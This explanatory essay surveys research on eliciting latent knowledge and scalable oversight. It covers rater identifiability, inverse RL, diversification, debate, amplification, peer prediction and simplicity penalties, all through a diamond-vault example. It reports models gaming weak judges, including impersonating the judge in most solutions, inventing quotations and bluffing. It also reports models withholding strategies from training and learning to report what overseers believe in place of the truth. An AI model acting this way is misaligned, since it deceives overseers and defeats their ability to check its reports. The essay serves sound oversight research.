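Suppose each rater says the diamond is present in 80% of cases, and any two raters both say so in 68%. One explanation is that the diamond is present in 80% of cases, and each rater says "yes" to 90% of those and to 40% of the rest. Another is that it is present in half the cases, and each rater says "yes" to all of those and to 60% of the rest. No amount of data from two raters could distinguish these explanations. Adding a third rater of the same kind would, because exactly one of the three would say "yes" in 10.8% of cases under the first explanation and in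 14.4% under the second.

The general solution takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of cases in which the diamond is present, and let dᵢ be how much more often rater i says "yes" when it is present than when it is absent. Then

- the covariance between raters i and j is Cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ
- the average product of all three raters' deviations from their own averages is T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d₁d₂d₃.

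The error rates cancel in the ratio

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, each covariance is 0.68 − 0.8² = 0.04 and T is −0.012, so the ratio is 2.25 and p is either 0.8 or 0.2. The solution p = 0.2 swaps the labels, so the diamond is present in 20% of cases, and the raters say "yes" to 40% of those and to 90% of the rest. More ratings cannot exclude this solution. Assuming that the raters do better than chance excludes it, and so does a case whose known answer shows which group is which.

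Having as many frequencies as unknowns is not always enough. If the third rater guesses, d₃ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition in 1977. For a question with r possible answers, each rater has r lists of response probabilities, one for each true answer. The rater's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number k such that any k of these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If every answer is sometimes the true one, and the three raters' ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the data determine everything except the names of the answers. For a yes/no question, the condition requires a total of 6, so none of the three raters may be guessing. For a question with three possible answers, it requires 8, so one rater may have rank 2.

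This result fails when overseers share blind spots. Suppose three overseers watch the vault's camera, and each misreads the picture in a random 5% of cases. Their errors are independent given what the camera shows, but not given where the diamond is, because a good fake fools all three. The method therefore recovers what the camera shows. It estimates that the diamond is present in 78% of cases and that each overseer is right 95% of the time, while the true figures are 72% and 86%.

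The data fit the model perfectly, and would still fit with a hundred overseers. A fourth rater gives 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns, which can expose errors that only some of the raters share. But the camera's errors affect every rater in the same way, so labels from this method would favor the belief rule and appear more accurate than they are. Raters who rely on different evidence, such as a camera, a scale and a chemical test, come closer to independence, though a robber skilled enough to fool all three would still make them all wrong together.

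### Changing the task or the environment

Watching one agent in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined in its reward function, but a second environment can remove this ambiguity. For example, suppose a guard is either at the door or in the vault, and decides every hour whether to stay or walk to the other place. With a discount factor of 0.9, an analyst could add 1 to the reward for staying in the vault, add 10 for walking out and subtract 9 for walking in without changing the guard's behavior. This kind of change to the reward is called potential shaping.

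Suppose the guard moves to a building where the connecting door jams half the time. The false reward still subtracts 9 for trying to walk in, but the attempt leads to the vault only half as often, so the terms no longer cancel. Compared with the true reward, the false one makes every attempt to enter worse by 4.5 and every attempt to leave better by 4.5. A guard with the false reward would spend less time in the vault than the real guard does, so records from the second building rule out the false reward.

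Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The environments differ enough if adding a constant is the only reward change that counts as shaping in both. This condition would fail if a rota moved the guard around regardless of what the guard chose. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments. If the two environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated behavior can produce large errors in the reward.

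The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes that the reward is the same in both buildings, which is another exclusion restriction. The data can sometimes refute this one. If no single reward function explains the behavior in both buildings, either the guard's reward changed or another assumption is false.

An analyst who can choose the tasks learns much faster. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a scheme in which a person chooses, for each state, whether to stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. The analyst adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, the state's own value plus the bonus must be at least 0. Each choice halves the range in which the value can lie, and one demonstration covers every state at once, so ten demonstrations narrow a range of −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability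 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), proves that changing only the environment's dynamics is enough, again with a number of experiments that grows logarithmically.

If someone else chooses the tasks, the data may never identify the true reward, for instance because the same task keeps coming up. The agent can still do well on that task by copying what the person did last time. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the number of serious mistakes an agent makes over any sequence of tasks, even if the reward remains undetermined. A long record of good behavior therefore doesn't show that the data have identified the objective.

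Real demonstrations are expensive, and developers usually have a fixed set of environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the whole set to estimate the reward roughly, then request demonstrations in whichever environment would add the most to what they already know. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. If no environment in the set reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations won't recover it, and that part may matter in other environments. If the expert acts suboptimally, a further error remains, proportional to how far the expert falls short.

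For the truth and belief rules, changing the environment helps only if the picture no longer reliably shows whether the diamond is there. Fifty vaults with reliable cameras give a model fifty training environments but no C or D cases. Adding a vault with a bad camera would not help either if its overseer believed the picture and wrote the labels.

### Training models that disagree

Developers do not always know which cases would separate the rules, but they can train several models and see where the models disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may have learned to recognize the animal or the background, and one labeled image of a cow in a desert would distinguish the two rules.

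Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs. Each output must fit the labeled data, and the outputs' answers on a separate set of unlabeled cases must be as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce a second output that relies on the same feature as the first and gives the opposite answer on every unlabeled case. The developers then label the cases on which the outputs disagree most and keep the output that gets the most right.

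Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which every water bird in the training set appeared over water and every land bird over land. On the group of test photographs where each method was least accurate, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary *ensemble* of separately trained models. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

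The labels are this effective because the unlabeled set contains cases where the two cues disagree, and because one output has learned the right cue. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined both conditions in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which, unlike DivDis, rewards outright disagreement, on pictures that each combined a digit with a photograph. DivDis did best when the two cues agreed on half of the unlabeled cases, and D-BAT when they agreed on none. At other levels of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and it approached chance as agreement neared 100%.

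This is discouraging for the vault, where the truth and belief rules agree on 90% of uses. Both rules give "yes" together in 70% of ordinary cases, while two independent rules with the same overall rates of "yes" would do so in 56%. A method that looks for independent rules in ordinary footage would therefore tend to miss this pair. The developers would have to add many C and D cases to the unlabeled set, and although they wouldn't need to label these cases, they would need some idea of how to produce them.

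*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) proposes using an image generator to make the unlabeled cases, since real ones are often scarce or expensive. A generator can recombine features from its training pictures, but it is unlikely to produce images of a tampering method that nobody has recorded.

Benoit and colleagues also found that replacing the best network design or pretraining method with the second best could lower performance by up to 20 percentage points. Training more than two outputs did not meaningfully improve results, although Lee and colleagues had used twenty to cover the whole range of possible rules in a simple two-dimensional problem. Labels are only used to choose among the trained outputs, so they cannot help if none of the outputs has learned the right rule.

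Disagreement is still a useful warning. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), an ensemble trained on images with a perfect shortcut gave confident but conflicting answers on almost every test image, though any one member would have looked reliable alone. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a different class of models might disagree on other cases. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) presents a method that flags cases where equally accurate models disagree, either on the case itself or on slight variations of it, and notes that the scores depend on the class of models, not on the data alone.

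Suppose that, in the vault example, one output has learned the belief rule and the other the "both" rule. They disagree on C cases, so the developers open the vault in one of these cases, find it empty and keep the "both" rule. On D cases the diamond is there, but both outputs report that it is gone. Because they agree, nothing prompts the developers to check.

Rejecting a bad rule is therefore not enough to establish the truth rule. The developers would also need a correct label for D and for every other kind of case that their list leaves out.

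## Judging whether oversight schemes supply the missing data

*Scalable oversight* methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. "Report the truth" and "report what overseers believe" give different answers only where the overseers are wrong, so a scheme can separate the two rules only if it produces correct labels for some of those cases. To judge a scheme, an analyst needs to find out which of these cases it labels correctly and which wrong rule still fits the resulting labels.

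Suppose an AI assistant, like the scale under the pedestal, exposes the tampering in 6 of the 8 C cases in every 100 uses. The overseer's labels then exclude the unaided overseer's belief rule but not the assisted overseer's. A model that follows the assisted belief rule is wrong only on the 2 C cases the assistant missed and the 2 D cases, so it is right 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the unaided rule.

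| What the help exposes | Accuracy of the assisted belief rule | Share of missing diamonds it reports |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 90% | 71% |
| three quarters of C | 96% | 93% |
| all of C | 98% | 100% |
| all of C and D | 100% | 100% |

Assistance improves the overseer's beliefs, which changes the answers given by the rule "report what overseers believe". That rule will still be wrong in some cases until the assisted overseer is right about every case that can arise. After that, it gives the same answers as "report the truth", so it doesn't matter which rule the model learned.

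If the two C cases that the assistant missed enter the training set, they get the wrong label, and the developers cannot remove them because they still look like A cases. A rise in the overseer's average accuracy is also weak evidence by itself, because the assistant's help might resolve only the cases that had confused the overseer and leave every confident mistake uncorrected.

### How debate works

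*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents on a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because only one agent can win, each has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One agent writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge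 can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate could produce a correct label for a C case in the same way. The overseer cannot follow a plan with thousands of commands, but could read the one command that replays yesterday's recording if a debater pointed to it.

The mathematical case for debate rests on how much a judge can learn from a single line of argument. In a board game that lasts 40 moves, with two options at each move, a judge working alone might have to examine 2⁴⁰ lines of play, or about a trillion, to find out which side can force a win. If two perfect players play the game once, the judge only has to look at the final position, because the side that can force a win will do so. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge's computing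 time can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the debate the judge has to inspect. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

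These theorems treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that the debaters and judge can consult on simple questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same framework. The theorems therefore guarantee the verdict that follows from human judgment at the end of every branch, and perfect play leads to the wrong verdict if people misjudge what they find there.

In the earlier example, an attack corrupts a camera's memory through a transistor effect that no person knows about. A debater could truthfully point to the command responsible, and the judge would see nothing wrong with it. Debate can therefore supply correct labels for C cases whose decisive step a person can recognize, but the rule "report what the judge would believe after a perfect debate" still fits the training data. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people sometimes carrying out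 a check incorrectly, but its guarantee requires a limit on how often they do so, and each application has to supply that limit.

### Arguments that neither side can refute

Perfect debaters can always find the flaw in a false argument, but real ones may not. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater splits a question into parts so that one of the answers must be wrong, but neither side can work out which.

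Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate obfuscated arguments with a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method finds them in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. A debater who claims the number is prime can split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and say none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but has to pick one range to contest, which the dishonest debater splits into ten again. An opponent who guesses will almost always end up in a range without a factor and lose. Such arguments also appeared in early experiments with human debaters.

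One way to avoid the problem is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For the program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up the main advantage of debating a single branch.

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the single branch and gives the two agents different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities. The game goes as follows:

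1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely a "yes" is. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice wins or loses by the gap between his earlier estimate and an answer drawn from his new probabilities.
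4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it at higher stakes.
5. At the last level, a person's judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that ten modules of a program are all sound, but one has a fault that neither agent can locate. Bob gives each module a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a module and bets that 90% is too low. She is right nine times in ten, gaining 0.1, and wrong one time in ten, losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten modules were sound and Alice knew it, she would win every time.

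Bob could still cheat an honest Alice by spreading a large error across many subclaims. Suppose all ten modules are sound, but he gives each a 95% chance of being sound and assumes that no two fail together. The chance that all ten are sound then comes to 50%. He has understated the whole claim by 50 percentage points but each module by only 5, so Alice can win only a little on whichever module she picks. The stakes therefore rise in each round by a factor ρ, which measures how far small errors in the subclaims can add up. In this example ρ is 10, but for the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do, it is only 4, however many studies there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument ρ-stable.

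Theorem 6.1 of their paper makes two promises about a debate with d levels:

- If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob can hold her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice.

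A payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) is therefore evidence that Alice answers nearly every question correctly. Theorem 6.2 applies this to training. Suppose Alice commits to the best strategy she can find and Bob responds as well as he can. She is then right with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that her knowledge and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01, so with ρ = 4 and three levels, each condition may fail on only one question in 25,600. With ρ = 10, the limit is one in a million.

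Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split a question into only a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. This could be a serious problem for the vault. The claim that none of a hundred commands touched the camera is false if even one did, so arguing it command by command gives ρ = 100. Owners who treated every rejected argument as a theft would get many false alarms.

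An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error and is the version to rely on.

### What a safety argument based on debate requires

Even if a game rewards true answers, training may not produce an honest model, and an honest model may not stay honest in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that made it. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter.

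The argument depends on four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, good play leads to correct answers, the error rate does not rise once the agent is in use, and the remaining errors do not together cause a disaster.

The first part could fail if the model avoids trying some strategies so that training never reinforces them. It might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second part depends on the people who judge the ends of the branches. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Developers could look for these by comparing human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may make different errors where no answers are known. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and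 judges who see only one branch could miss the switch.

To keep the error rate down in use, the developers would submit every answer and action to debate and regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. C cases would then enter the training set soon after they first appear in use, which changes the identification problem. If debate labels them correctly, an agent following the old belief rule starts to lose reward. If the judges make the same mistake every time, retraining teaches the agent to repeat it.

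The agent can also make mistakes between one round of training and the next. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to *low-stakes* settings, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a little damage. The argument would not cover a vault with one irreplaceable diamond. They don't think current techniques could support a strong case of this kind, but they hope further research will change that.

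### What debate experiments have found

Early experiments gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two copies of a language model argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for the answer it has been given. Verdicts were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This setting favors debate because a debater who knows the right answer can usually quote a passage that supports it.

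Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Such a consultant is easy to beat because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

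*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a stronger baseline. In the baseline, a model writes an answer it considers right and argues for it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The debate condition adds a critic that says whether it agrees before the judge decides. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge recognizes correct and incorrect answers.

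| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the improvement needed in C cases, where the overseer mistakenly accepts a false "yes". The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general law. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

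People who start with a mistaken belief are more like the vault's overseer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, arranged for about half of their judges to start that way. Their human experiments had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technical topics. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance.

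The gain is encouraging, but 42% of the verdicts after a debate were still wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Combining several judges' votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. When groups of similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, minorities gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

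These experiments measure the labels, but during training a model can learn where the labels are wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made judges 4 percentage points more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not help.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative training experiment so far. The researchers trained a model on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. They did not use the correct answers in training, but used them to measure what the model had learned. In the baseline, the model submitted a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge decided,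 and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before and accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

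The critic removed some of the judge's learnable mistakes, so models gained less by copying the judge. But the critic also had an incentive to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

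They also trained critics on the correct answers. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. So a model can identify a C case and still fail to get it labeled correctly. It remains open whether debate would work as well on questions without a checkable answer.

### Splitting the task into parts

A much simpler form of help is to let people chat with an AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or the same people unaided.

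*Amplification* builds on this kind of help. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants, and combines the replies. Developers then train a model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder questions. *Recursive reward modeling* applies a similar idea to feedback. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, models that have learned to predict human preferences provide the feedback for training other, increasingly capable models.

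Both schemes can produce correct labels for C cases that are too long or complicated for one person. If a plan has a thousand commands, a thousand assistants can each check one. But neither scheme helps with a harmful command that would look harmless to anyone who examined it. The training data would therefore still fit the rule "report what a person would conclude after working through every part".

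The schemes also rely on the assistants' honesty, which is the property in question. An assistant that follows the belief rule tells the person what they would have concluded anyway, so its answers provide no new labels. To see whether anything else goes wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, amplification or a similar scheme does produce assistants that answer as honestly as they can.

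### Scoring answers against each other

*Peer prediction* tries to avoid the need for correct labels by rewarding respondents according to how their answers relate to those of others. In a simple version, two respondents answer the same question, and their score is how often they agree on the same case minus how often they would agree on two unrelated cases. The subtraction removes any reward for always giving the same answer.

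In the vault, two reporters that follow the same rule always agree on the same case. If each answers "yes" in a fraction p of cases, they agree on unrelated cases at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², so their score is 2p(1 − p).

| Rule both reporters follow | Share of "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| both | 70% | 0.42 |
| truth | 72% | 0.40 |
| belief | 78% | 0.34 |
| either | 80% | 0.32 |
| always say yes | 100% | 0 |

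The truth rule does better than the belief rule here only because it divides the cases more evenly. If C made up 2% of cases and D 8%, the two scores would be reversed.

A reporter also does best by following whichever rule the other follows. If the other follows the truth rule, the truth rule scores 0.40 and the belief rule 0.28. If the other follows the belief rule, the belief rule scores 0.34 and the truth rule 0.28. Training could therefore settle on either rule. If one of the two is a person watching the camera, training favors only the belief rule.

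This kind of scoring excludes careless and uninformative answers, which is useful when respondents have their own evidence and no common falsehood to agree on, but it provides no correct labels for C cases. Estimating raters' error rates from their disagreements has the same limitation, because it can't distinguish a fake that fools every rater from the truth.

### When training learns more cheaply than people can

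Besides inspecting plans, honest assistants could teach people facts that nobody knew before, such as the effect that corrupts the camera's memory. Christiano and colleagues call this automating science, where science includes everything people do to improve their understanding, from experiments to reading and argument. With this better understanding, a person could stage and correctly label tampering that no unaided person could have thought of.

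They object that science may take far more computation than gradient descent. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge by adjusting numbers until the predictions improved, whereas science has to express its discoveries in a form that people can follow. In their example, training a future model to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Buhl and colleagues have a similar worry about debate, because a model may have learned some things only as rules of thumb from a great many examples, and turning these into step-by-step arguments might take enormous argument trees.

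Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Developers with unlimited resources might eventually understand everything the predictor has learned, but under this limit their labels would reflect only the best science they could do with the resources available. A reporter could then fit every label by learning to output what a person with that science would believe. It would fail on tampering that the predictor represents but such a person would not recognize.

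*Imitative generalization* tries to close this gap by using training to select what people should believe. It searches over possible additions to a person's beliefs, predicts the forecasts the person would make after adopting each one, and keeps the addition that gives the best forecasts. For example, one candidate might be a note that a certain pattern of heat makes the camera's memory fail. If people who accept the note predict the next few seconds of video better than people who don't, the search is more likely to keep it, without anyone first having to discover the effect by experiment. People then use their new beliefs to operate the vault and label the results.

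Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than debate or amplification, but again suppose it works. The labels would then rule out a reporter that relies on the best science people had the resources to do.

The remaining difficulty is *ontology mismatch*, where the model and people describe the world in different terms. Imitative generalization looks for the picture of the world that best predicts the video. That picture might add facts about transistors and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber", or it might replace those concepts with others. In the second case, a person who adopted the picture could predict every frame of the video and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

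The mismatch between the model's features and a person's can be mild. If the model tracks whether the diamond is at each point in space, we can find out whether it is in the vault by adding up the values for the points inside. Lang and Forré show that an analyst can use a model's features in place of a person's if a linear translation like this one connects the two and also matches what the person believes after seeing each observation. The translation is harder if the model tracks only atoms, because whether carbon atoms form a diamond depends on how they are arranged.

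People might still recognize the right translation when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program. Working out its rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program in hand, people might match its parts to everyday objects within a few years. This hope does not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who want a procedure that would identify the right translation for any model. Without one, the developers' search for a reporter may still find the belief rule.

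### Typical cases and the worst case

Each objection in this chain describes a possible failure, and Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they find one plausible case in which it fails. A developer could reasonably reply that the cases that arise in practice may be easier. A language model learns largely from human writing, which is some reason to expect it to have a concept of a diamond. Most thefts may also rely on tricks that an assisted person can recognize. If help left only one undetected C case per 1,000 uses and dealt with all the D cases, the assisted belief rule would be right 99.9% of the time.

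Christiano and colleagues accept that some of the simplest methods are likely to be useful in practice. They focus on the worst case because a method that works only while AI systems cannot outwit people could fail soon after they can, perhaps with little warning. They also think it may be easier to find a method that works in every simplified case than to wait for evidence from messy real ones.

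How well past cases predict undetected tampering depends on how the owners use the model. If plans come from people or from a weak search, the past rate is a fair guide to the future. A strong search tends to select plans whose faults the overseer cannot see, so undetected tampering that occurred in one past case in 1,000 could become common. Experiments also suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

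## Using assumptions and the model's internals where data run out

Developers who cannot get labels for every kind of case can still shrink the identified set by excluding some rules in advance, as economists routinely do. For example, an experimenter who can heat a sample only to 30 degrees may assume that the outcome rises in a straight line with temperature, and use a few measurements to predict the outcome at 60 degrees. Such an assumption about the shape of a relationship is called a *functional form*. Measurements below 30 degrees could show that the line bends in that range, but they cannot show what happens at 60.

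Suppose the analyst assumes that the model's answer about the vault depends on the diamond alone or on the camera picture alone. This excludes the "either" and "both" rules, which depend on the two together, and leaves the truth rule and the belief rule. The labels on A and B are no evidence for or against the assumption, because all four rules fit them.

A *normalization* is a milder restriction. Setting the guard's reward for waiting to 0 selected one of many reward functions that have the same best policy in that building. Choosing the truth rule over the belief rule is not a normalization, because the two rules give opposite answers on C and D.

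### How a regularizer chooses between rules

In machine learning, developers usually express a preference between rules instead of excluding some outright. A *regularizer* is a penalty added to the error on the training labels, so that training minimizes

error + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that the developers choose. If the labels are all correct, the truth rule and the belief rule both have an error of zero. The one with the smaller penalty then wins, however small λ is.

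Suppose the truth rule has a penalty of 3 and the belief rule a penalty of 5, and the overseer has mislabeled some C cases that make up 1% of the training set. The truth rule now has an error of 0.01, so it beats the belief rule only if λ is above 0.005. But if λ is too large, training can select a simple rule that fits the labels badly. "Always say yes" is wrong on the B cases, which are about 22% of the training set. If it has no penalty, it beats the truth rule once λ passes 0.07. Between these limits, training selects the truth rule despite the overseer's mistakes.

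Training with a regularizer favors some of the rules that fit the data over others, so Theorem 5.2 of Friedl and colleagues does not apply to it. Developers instead have to assume that the truth rule has a smaller penalty than the rule that reports what overseers believe. They can measure the penalty of the reporter that training produces, but they cannot tell from the labels which rule it follows.

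### Which rule is simpler?

Christiano and colleagues first consider a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. There is a good argument that this penalty favors the truth rule. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, so a translator only has to locate the answer inside the predictor. A simulator needs a whole model of how people reason from pictures to conclusions, even to answer one question.

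The counterexample is a very large predictor whose concepts differ from ours. The simulator's length depends only on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator may get longer with each layer of concepts it has to cross, such as from fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to solid objects. At some point it becomes more complex than the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, where each cell's next state depends on its current state and how many of its neighbors are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that sit still, flicker or move. To determine whether an object is present, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, while the simulator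 stores only how people expect objects to behave.

Suppose there are five kinds of object, each cell of a pattern takes one bit to store, and a description of how people expect objects to behave takes 10,000 bits. The translator is shorter as long as the objects have fewer than 2,000 cells each. A square object with 45 cells on each side has 2,025. As objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion, but the description of their behavior grows much less.

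The simulator and the translator can both be shortened further. A predictor trained on a world with people in it probably already contains a model of human reasoning, which the simulator could reuse. The translator may not need to define a diamond in terms of atoms. It could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, then search for the one function of the predictor's state that fits these facts. It is hard to describe this search in a way that rules out "whatever people would call a diamond after watching the video", which fits the same facts.

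The dispute therefore depends on how closely a particular model's concepts match ours. A language model that shares our concept of a diamond probably also has a good model of what people believe about diamonds, so both rules may be short, and simplicity is then weak evidence for either.

### Penalties on time and on late information

A penalty on computation time might also favor the translator. The simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even finding the right ones could take longer than simulating a person.

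This counterexample is weaker than the one for complexity, because some inferences are very hard for a simulator. For example, a person could in principle work out the contents of an encrypted message, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Encrypted messages do not help the translator, because the predictor cannot read them either. But the translator would be faster than the simulator if the training set contained enough questions whose answers were hard to infer from the video and easy to read off from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists.

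A third penalty relies on the predictor producing the video last. The simulator needs that video, but the translator can use earlier results about the diamond. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips on camera. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for its own computation plus the computation needed to produce whatever it reads. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself.

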